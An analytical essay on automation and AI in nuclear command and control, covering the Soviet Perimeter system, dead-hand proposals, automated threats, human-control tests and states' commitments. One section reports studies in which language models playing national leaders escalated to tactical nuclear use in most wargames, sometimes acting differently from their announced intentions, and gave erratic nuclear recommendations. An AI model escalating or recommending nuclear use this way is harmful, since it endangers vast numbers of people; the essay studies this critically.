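### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and mobile launchers survive because an enemy can't find and track them for long enough to hit them. Horowitz and colleagues think that machine learning could help an enemy do this by sifting large amounts of sensor data, and that uncrewed vessels could shadow submarines. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the possibility that future AI could make the oceans transparent, so that submarines could no longer hide in them.

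Sensor range is the main obstacle at sea. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 4 million square kilometres of water, about 1 per cent of the world's ocean, and an underwater drone can detect it from 10 kilometres away. Each drone covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take:

4,000,000 ÷ 314 ≈ 12,700 drones

If the range were 50 kilometres, about 510 drones would be enough. Better software can extend the range by picking fainter sounds out of the noise. The area covered grows with the square of the range, so even a moderate improvement greatly reduces the number of drones needed. But software can't recover a sound that never reaches the sensor, and navies keep making their submarines quieter.

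An enemy could avoid the search by following each submarine from port. The number of submarines then matters a great deal. If an enemy had a 90 per cent chance of staying with any one submarine, independently of the others, it would have a 90 per cent chance of tracking the whole force of a country with one boat at sea. Against eight boats, its chance would be:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An attacker would have to sink every submarine at nearly the same moment, before the crews received an order to fire. Any that escaped could carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

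On land, a launcher is easier to find, but it can drive away. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position by the time a missile arrives half an hour later, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead could wreck a truck within 3 kilometres (another invented figure), the attacker would need more than 40 warheads for one launcher. If the missile arrived in ten minutes, five or six would do. Horowitz and colleagues warn more generally that a disarming strike needs real-time information. Occasional satellite pictures aren't enough, however well a computer analyses them. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, while tunnels and decoys would make it harder.

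None of this suggests that the United States or Russia is about to lose its second-strike capability. A country with one submarine on patrol or a few dozen launchers has more reason to worry. If 15 per cent of mobile launchers survived an attack, as Soviet planners expected of their own, a country with 20 launchers would have three left. Horowitz and colleagues think it more likely that states will believe automation enables a disarming strike than that it actually will. A frightened government might therefore automate its launches in response to a capability its enemy does not have.

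### Orders from leaders who may be dead

Governments have dealt with the possible death of their leaders in different ways. The United States used predelegation, which means authorising someone below the national leader in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower signed a basic authorisation in 1957, and detailed instructions to senior commanders followed in 1959. The commanders could use nuclear weapons against an attack if there was no time to get the president's decision or no way to reach him.

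Blair wrote in 1993 that versions of this arrangement had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and presumably still existed. He called it America's own doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The comparison is fair in one respect, since both systems depended on much the same conditions: nuclear explosions on home soil and silence from the leadership. But a general facing those conditions can still decide to wait. However, delegation lets several people besides the president start a nuclear war, and one of them might misread the situation or act without good cause.

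Britain gives its officers less discretion. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the captain of each of the four missile submarines, to be opened only if Britain seems to have been destroyed. The commonly reported options are to retaliate, hold fire, use the captain's own judgment, or put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The captain has to establish that Britain has been destroyed, but the prime minister has usually already made the moral and political decision, in peacetime and with time to think. Because the letter's contents are secret, an order not to retaliate deters an enemy just as well as an order to fire.

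The letters work only because British crews can launch without a code from outside. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, suggests that the United States "could even simply send" its submarines out with such a letter, but an American captain's launch key is in a coded safe. For the captain to be able to retaliate, either the letter would have to contain the code to the safe or the Navy would have to remove the lock.

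### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, the back-up command network that the armed forces tested in 1984. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s. Putting together Blair, Podvig and Horowitz and colleagues gives roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command that readies the launch channels also allows a reserve command post to issue a launch order if certain conditions are met. In Blair's, the General Staff sends a radio bunker south of Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
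2. Sensors watch for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it is still in contact with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives, it waits for a set time, which accounts put at between about 15 minutes and an hour.
5. Authority to launch passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker.
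6. Command rockets take off and, during a flight of about 30 minutes, broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles, which can fire without their own crews.

The rockets had to survive the attack too. Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet silos.

Several conditions must hold before a launch, but one event could satisfy most of them. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether an accident or a terrorist attack, would set off the sensors and might kill the leaders and cut the link to the General Staff. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. If the leaders were dead, the officers in the bunker would have had to make that judgment with very little information.

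The main protection was that the system was normally off, as Korobushin said when his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it. In a crisis, however, the system would be on, and false alarms would be more dangerous. RAND treats a false indication of an attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war between Russia and the United States. According to Podvig, Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But a launch would not have been unauthorised if the leaders had properly switched the system on and it had then responded to a false alarm.

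### How automatic was it?

The accounts disagree most about the duty officers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) puts three officers in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising an article in Wired, describes one man with a launch button. Blair mentions a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while machines did the rest. The number of officers matters less than their role. They were a safeguard only if they had to decide whether to retaliate, or if they disobeyed.

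Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that there was no such decision to make, because a system already in place would launch all the remaining missiles even if every command centre and leader had gone, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Hines interviewed Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missile systems. Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it was "never realized", according to the record in Hines and colleagues. Surikov added that Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, a trusted general.

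Both records are summaries from an interviewer's notes, so a careless phrase or a mistranslation could explain part of the contradiction. The two men may also have been talking about different things. The 1984 test showed that the command rockets worked, and Surikov denied only that anyone had built the automatic trigger. Korobushin may have described the whole design as if it were in service.

The documentary evidence favours Surikov's account. Podvig found that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that would be switched on in a period of threat, with the adversary notified that it was active. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though outsiders do not know how much discretion the reserve post's officers had. Most likely, Perimeter was a very robust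 system for sending an order but still relied on people, and full automation remained a proposal.

There is less evidence about the system today. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, and in 2018 a former commander said that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Neither remark establishes whether the system became more automatic, since the improvements could just as easily have been new rockets and radios.

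Moscow kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, which makes no sense if it was meant to deter them. Two of Wired's Soviet sources, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. If that is right, a partly automated system gave people more time to decide. This may be the best argument for such a system, but it also holds without an automatic trigger, as long as leaders are confident that somebody will be able to respond.

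### The case for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), the best-known proposal for an American equivalent, argues that new weapons are shrinking the time a president would have to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, about a fifth of an ICBM's flight time. Stealthy cruise missiles might reach Washington undetected and destroy the command network before the president could use it.

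Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to ride out an attack, for instance by putting ICBMs on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same danger and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three and offered AI as a fourth option. They conceded that AI's failures "are numerous" and said their main concern was to get Washington to deal with the lost time.

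Five years later they described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would review possible attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to a scenario and authorise the response itself. The president would switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would step in if they did not.

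O'Brien replied that the new weapons change little. A hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ICBM over a long distance, so it gives more warning. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, and American missile submarines would still be at sea after any such attack. O'Brien also doubted that a computer could cope with the information available in a war. Computers play Go better than people, but both players in Go can see every stone, whereas an enemy in a nuclear crisis would feed false data to American sensors and destroy some of them. O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, more back-up communications, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air.

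AI has improved greatly since 2019, so the comparison with Go is less persuasive than it was. But missing or planted data remains a problem for any analyst, human or machine. If no sensor detects a stealthy missile before it reaches Washington, an automated system connected to the same sensors will miss it too.

The American proposal is riskier than Perimeter in one respect, because its automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A false alarm could therefore start a war. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but not if they all received the same false data. Making the system wait for explosions would remove much of this danger, and the surviving submarines could still retaliate, but it would sacrifice the speed that was the reason for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

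Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises and would face the launch decision without having practised it. The most useful part of their proposal is preparing the president for that decision, which does not require the automatic mode. A president could hold the planning conference, join the exercises and use the manual mode while still deciding whether to launch.

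The arrangements differ in who judges that the conditions for retaliation have been met, and in who then acts.

| Arrangement | Leader's part beforehand | Who judges that the conditions are met | Who starts the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predelegation | Sets the conditions | Senior commander | Commander gives the order; crews launch |
| British letters | Chooses the response | Submarine captain | Captain and crew |
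| Perimeter, as Podvig describes it | Gives the preliminary command | Reserve command post, using sensors | Officers at the post |
| Perimeter, as Korobushin describes it | Switches the system on | Sensors | Nobody |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Chooses responses and switches the system on | Algorithms | The system authorises the response |

### Throwing away the steering wheel

Lowther and McGiffin wanted the president to announce the switch to automatic mode because they hoped the announcement would restrain an enemy. Automation used in this way is a commitment device, which makes a threat believable by making it hard to withdraw.

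The logic of automated threats goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied nuclear bargaining. If two countries can destroy each other, carrying out a nuclear threat would be suicidal, so neither has much reason to believe the other's threats. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can create a real risk that a nuclear war will start without promising to start one. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

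A threatened country that weighed costs coldly would back down when:

chance of nuclear use > cost of backing down ÷ cost of a nuclear attack

If a nuclear attack would be 50 times as bad as backing down, a 2 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify backing down. A threat may therefore work even if the target thinks it will probably not be carried out.

Leaders can raise that chance by putting forces on high alert or delegating authority to officers, but a person still has to choose to launch. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a computer removes more of the choice, because it does not take into account that launching would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) stresses that automation could serve an aggressor. Perimeter was defensive, meant to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear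 attack, but a country could also invade a neighbour and then use an automated threat to keep the neighbour's allies out.

### The experiment on MPs and the public

Schwartz and Horowitz registered their hypotheses in advance and tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin has publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

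Respondents then read one of two endings. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. In both, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

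The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060. Each person saw one version. In the second experiment, the researchers dropped the sentences about who made the final decision, in case their blunt wording had inflated the effect. The third experiment, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 MPs. Because the group was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order.

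| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

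The effects on willingness to fight are modest. In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying him, depending on the version. Among MPs, a nine-point difference is about ten people. The reported p-value of about 0.02 implies that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from very roughly 1 to 17 points.

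The MPs' answers also fit poorly with the theory that automation works by making the threat more believable. MPs thought nuclear use was equally likely in both versions, but they were less willing to fight when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Showing MPs both versions may also have drawn their attention to the difference between them.

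In the first experiment, automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three to rise. The result suggests that automating a threat might do an aggressor less political harm than they had thought, although the public already felt so threatened in both versions that its sense of threat had little room to rise.

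### A threat that anyone can fake

Respondents to the scenario did not have to judge whether the automated system existed and was switched on, which is the hardest question. In the game of chicken, the other driver can see the steering wheel fly out of the window, but a rival state can't see a launch program, which is software inside a guarded building. Horowitz and colleagues describe a state that automates its response but cannot prove it. They compare it to a driver who has torn out the wheel but can't throw it from the car, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer steer.

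Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more convincing with a test, public statements that would be embarrassing to retract, or private messages. A test can show that a system works, but not that it will still be on a month later or that the leader has no hidden way to stop it. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that an adversary doesn't need to be certain the claim is true, because even a small chance that it is might make the adversary more cautious. That is reasonable, but doubt would shrink an effect that is already modest. If people gave the claim a one-in-five chance of being true, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point rise in the first experiment would fall to about 2.5 points.

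Bluffing is also safer for the leader who makes the threat, because a fake system cannot start a war by mistake. A real system carries that risk and brings no advantage if nobody believes in it. A sensible leader would therefore be inclined to announce an automatic system and leave it off. Adversaries can work this out, so they would have reason to doubt even a leader who had switched it on.

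## When a person acts but a machine has in effect decided

A government can keep a person at the last step of a nuclear launch after software has settled almost everything that step depends on. The person still gives the order or turns the key, but their control is nominal because software has framed the warning, the options and the time left so tightly that they could hardly do anything else. Keeping them there can mislead others into thinking a person is in charge, perhaps without the government meaning to. A leader who announces an automatic launch system but leaves it off creates the opposite false impression.

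Nominal control need not break any launch rule, so spotting it takes a different test. A person has real control over a decision to the extent that four conditions hold:

- The person has time to judge the matter, beyond the time it takes to carry out the procedure.
- The person has independent information, meaning something to check the machine's account against that the machine did not produce.
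- The person can really refuse, or at least delay, without a penalty so severe that almost nobody would accept it.
- The person understands roughly what the machine did, including what it left out and how often it is wrong.

Most descriptions of "meaningful human control" also include time to decide, the ability to refuse, and understanding. Independent information gets less attention, but the other conditions do little good without it. A president who had a whole day to study a false display, but no other source to check it against, would probably still believe it.

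### A missile crew and a president

The result of the test depends on the person's job, because a missile crew only verifies and executes an order, while a president is supposed to judge whether to give one.

| Condition | Minuteman crew checking an order | President considering launch under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | Enough to compare codes | Probably under ten minutes |
| Independent information | Codes in the crew's own safe | Knowledge of the political situation; nearly all data on the attack comes through the warning system |
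| Ability to refuse | Can withhold a vote, but other crews can override it | Full authority to wait, under pressure from the possible loss of the silo missiles |
| Understanding | Good for the codes; a computer assigns the targets | Depends on the briefing, and presidents do not join the regular exercises |

The crew has real control over its narrow task of checking the codes. It never decided whether to go to war, so automation can't take that judgment away, but automation could make the code check nominal. In one hypothetical design, which is not a known plan for Sentinel, a computer would compare the codes and show the officers a green light. Two crews would still have to turn their keys, but all four officers would be relying on copies of one program, so a fault that produced a false green light in one control centre could produce it in both.

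The president does worse on the test even without AI. The condition AI would probably change most is independent information. At present the satellites and radars report separately, and officers can see when they disagree, which is how staff recognised the false alarm of June 1980. Software could merge every source into one line, such as "attack, 94 per cent", which would be quicker to read but could hide the disagreement. Asking the NORAD commander for a second opinion would help less if the commander had read the same line.

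A president who waits does much better on the test, because after half an hour the presence or absence of explosions is evidence that doesn't depend on how a display presents it. The deadline for launching under attack therefore does more than the software to make a president's control nominal. Software makes the problem worse when its output leads a president to believe that the deadline is real.

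### What the US military wants from AI

In late 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that if a president asked for a plan that did not exist, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI could also speed up the processing of intelligence and help him keep track of his own forces. He ruled out anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, and said that a person must always make the decision.

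Faster planning would help a president who wanted an option smaller than the prepared ones. But planners who receive an option from a computer in two minutes have less chance to notice what is wrong with it than if they had spent two hours building it, so they have to take more of it on trust. The president would still choose, but from options that nobody in the room fully understood.

Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command said at a symposium in 2025 that AI could also pick the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many routes an enemy had compromised. This seems to be one of the safer uses. A bad route could delay or lose an order, but it could not create one as long as crews still checked the codes themselves.

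Neuman said that people had to stay in the loop because an AI is only as good as its data. But he also said that their role should only be to inform and to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". That role is reasonable for a communications officer, but a president limited to it would have only nominal control. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara did assure the same audience that the president would always decide whether to use the weapons.

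Admiral Richard Correll, who now leads Strategic Command, has talked more about what rivals might do with AI. In an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that AI could help adversaries improve their cyberattacks and speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that he also described integrating AI and autonomous systems as part of the current modernisation, alongside replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers.

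Less is known about what the nuclear forces already use. According to Agahi, American early-warning systems use semi-automated software to detect and track launches. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss. Combining the data this way could hide a disagreement between sensors, depending on what the tool shows its users. Outsiders do not know whether AI already drafts strike options at Strategic Command. Even The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an alarmed article from June 2026, presents AI in the nuclear system as something the country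 is moving quickly towards.

Conventional forces have gone much further. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that US commanders in the 2026 war against Iran reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which finds and sorts possible targets, to get in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Before that war, an Army corps using Maven had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people with 20 people.

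Agahi uses the same war to warn against relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, and cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Unverified intelligence can also mislead people who don't use AI, but when a staff of 20 does the work of 2,000, far fewer people might notice that a building is a school.

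### Do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1990s and distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

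Lyell and Coiera's 2016 research review reported an older finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Designers of a nuclear warning system want it to be right nearly every time, but that reliability may leave its users poorly prepared for when it is wrong.

Until recently there was almost no experimental evidence on automation bias in soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and found that automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with the 702 people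 from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst (neither was real), and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. They measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

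| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the matched public. They also took account of how well the source had been tested, as a well-trained user should. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source had been thoroughly tested as when it had not, while the matched public hardly distinguished between the two.

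Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That is probably a mistake, or at least a large exaggeration. They counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which anyone received AI advice:

702 people × 5 rounds × 0.45 ≈ 1,580

So the count seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. In those rounds, someone who was already right had no reason to switch, but would be counted as having rejected good advice.

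The comparison between the groups has weaknesses too. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, about what guessing would give. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Training is a plausible explanation for the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot establish it.

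Identifying an aircraft from a picture is also very different from judging a nuclear warning. The cadets were about 22, faced no danger, and are joining a service that has no nuclear weapons. Most importantly, they could check the advice by looking at the wings and tail themselves. The harder rounds, with one feature hidden, were more like a missile warning, but the researchers had to leave them out because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was wrong. The experiment therefore suggests that trained people usually resist bad advice when they can check it, but doesn't show what they do when they can't.

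### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested escalated in wargames between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The two sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

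At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When a model made a nuclear threat or attack, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the games sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

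Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios they came with. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for launch under attack, because a model that gave restrained advice in tests without a deadline might give quite different advice when a government had ten minutes to decide.

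The rules of the game probably explain some of the violence. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also told the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. A model that reasoned well about how to win would learn to escalate. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same conditions, so the set-up cannot have determined everything. That is true, but it doesn't show how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

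Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, in which they gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by specialists. They varied the country the model was advising and, in the 76 escalation scenarios, the wording. They asked every version five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

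In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Every model recommended use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude never did.

That looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both tests. Some of the gap is arithmetic. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

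1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

So even a fairly restrained adviser could often lead to nuclear use over a long crisis. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and the way each move provoked the next.

The models often gave different answers to the same prompt, which is the more useful result for anyone considering such a tool. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM. The average rate was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect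 the countries' real policies.

The researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable without making them better founded. A president who received one recommendation would not know that another run might have produced the opposite one. Running the model many times and showing the spread of answers would take little extra time and would help meet the condition of understanding.

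Neither simulation included a person who received the advice and then decided. For a leader with a machine adviser, what matters is roughly:

chance of acting on bad advice = chance that the advice is bad × chance that the leader follows it

The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues help estimate the first term, but neither compared the models with human players or experts, and most nuclear crises have no agreed correct answer. The West Point experiment helps estimate the second, but only for judgments about pictures of aircraft. Multiplying results from such different tests would be meaningless. The two terms may also not be independent, since a model that argues well for a bad option is more likely to persuade someone. Simulations can show that a particular model is too erratic to trust, or that a deadline or a change of wording alters its advice, but not what a president would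 do with that advice. Jensen and colleagues list experiments with people and models together, and answers from human experts, among the work still to be done. Newer models have also replaced most of the models in both tests, so the percentages are already out of date.

### When automation strengthens control

Supporters of automation argue that it could make human control more real, mainly by giving people more time to decide and by removing false alarms. Both arguments are sound up to a point.

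The first factor is time. In an invented example, a missile needs 30 minutes to arrive, and the military uses 6 to detect and assess it, 6 to assemble advisers and options, and 8 to send the order and launch. That leaves the president 10 minutes to decide. Software that halved the time for the first two tasks would raise this to 16. If a missile from a nearby submarine arrived in 15 minutes, the same software would give the president one minute instead of none. It would save six minutes in both cases, but the president would still have little chance to think in the second.

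The benefit of the extra minutes also depends on who gets them. A president could use them to question the warning, but a military worried about losing its silos could use them to launch earlier, leaving the president no better off. Only a rule or a well-practised habit can settle in advance who gets the time.

The argument about false alarms is a matter of multiplication. Suppose a warning system produces ten serious false alarms a year and leaders would believe one in a thousand:

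10 × 0.001 = 0.01 believed false alarms a year, or one a century

Software that removed 95 per cent of the false alarms would leave one every two years. If leaders stayed as sceptical as before, they would believe one false alarm in 2,000 years. But they would have good reason to become less sceptical, because any alarm that survived the software would be more likely to be real. If they came to believe one in 50, the benefit would disappear:

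0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

The remaining false alarms would also be the most convincing, and the staff would have had less practice at recognising them. So better software makes a mistaken launch less likely only if trust in it grows more slowly than its false alarms decline. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that this will not happen by itself. The cadets' results, though, suggest that training might slow the growth of trust.

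Some uses would strengthen control under almost any conditions. A program that could only raise doubts, by reporting that a sensor was behaving oddly or that two sources disagreed, would inform a leader without pushing towards a launch. Its worst failure would be to cast doubt on a real attack, and a country with secure submarines could tolerate that mistake. American warhead designers already accept a similar asymmetry when they let a machine disable a weapon but require a human signal to make one usable.

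A country that expected a first strike to destroy its whole arsenal would be more tempted by software that confirmed attacks quickly and had a launch option ready. Its leader might still have to press the button, as most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form. But a leader with a few minutes left, a single merged assessment and no way to retaliate later would fail at least three of the four conditions.

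## What states have promised, and what could be checked

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes commitments by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Apart from one clause of American law, these are political statements, and they give outsiders no right to check compliance. They also cover different stages of a strike: informing (warning, intelligence and the preparation of options), deciding (the leader's choice) and executing (from the order to the launch).

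### The exact words

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's review of nuclear policy, published that October, kept most of this wording but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop".

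In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower statement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It does not cover the information used to make that decision or the steps that follow it.

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Under this wording, the president is presumed to make the decision, and the principle does not cover the information the president receives. The section is also a statement of policy rather than a prohibition, since it uses "should not" instead of "shall not".

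China's white paper of November 2025 is vaguer than the statement Xi made a year earlier. It calls for human beings to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. Saalman notes that China used similar wording at the United Nations in 2021, before it agreed to mention nuclear weapons explicitly, and sees the return to that wording as a sign that Chinese policy could change. The Arms Control Association still lists the 2024 statement among China's commitments.

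India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN meeting that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Misri's wording could include decisions to move weapons or fit warheads, whereas Tewari's covers only their use. The difference is probably accidental, but a later government could exploit it.

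Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urges other nuclear-armed states to endorse it. It has also endorsed the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the 2022 formula about human control in informing and executing such decisions. Pakistan has accepted more on paper than India or China, neither of which endorsed the blueprint.

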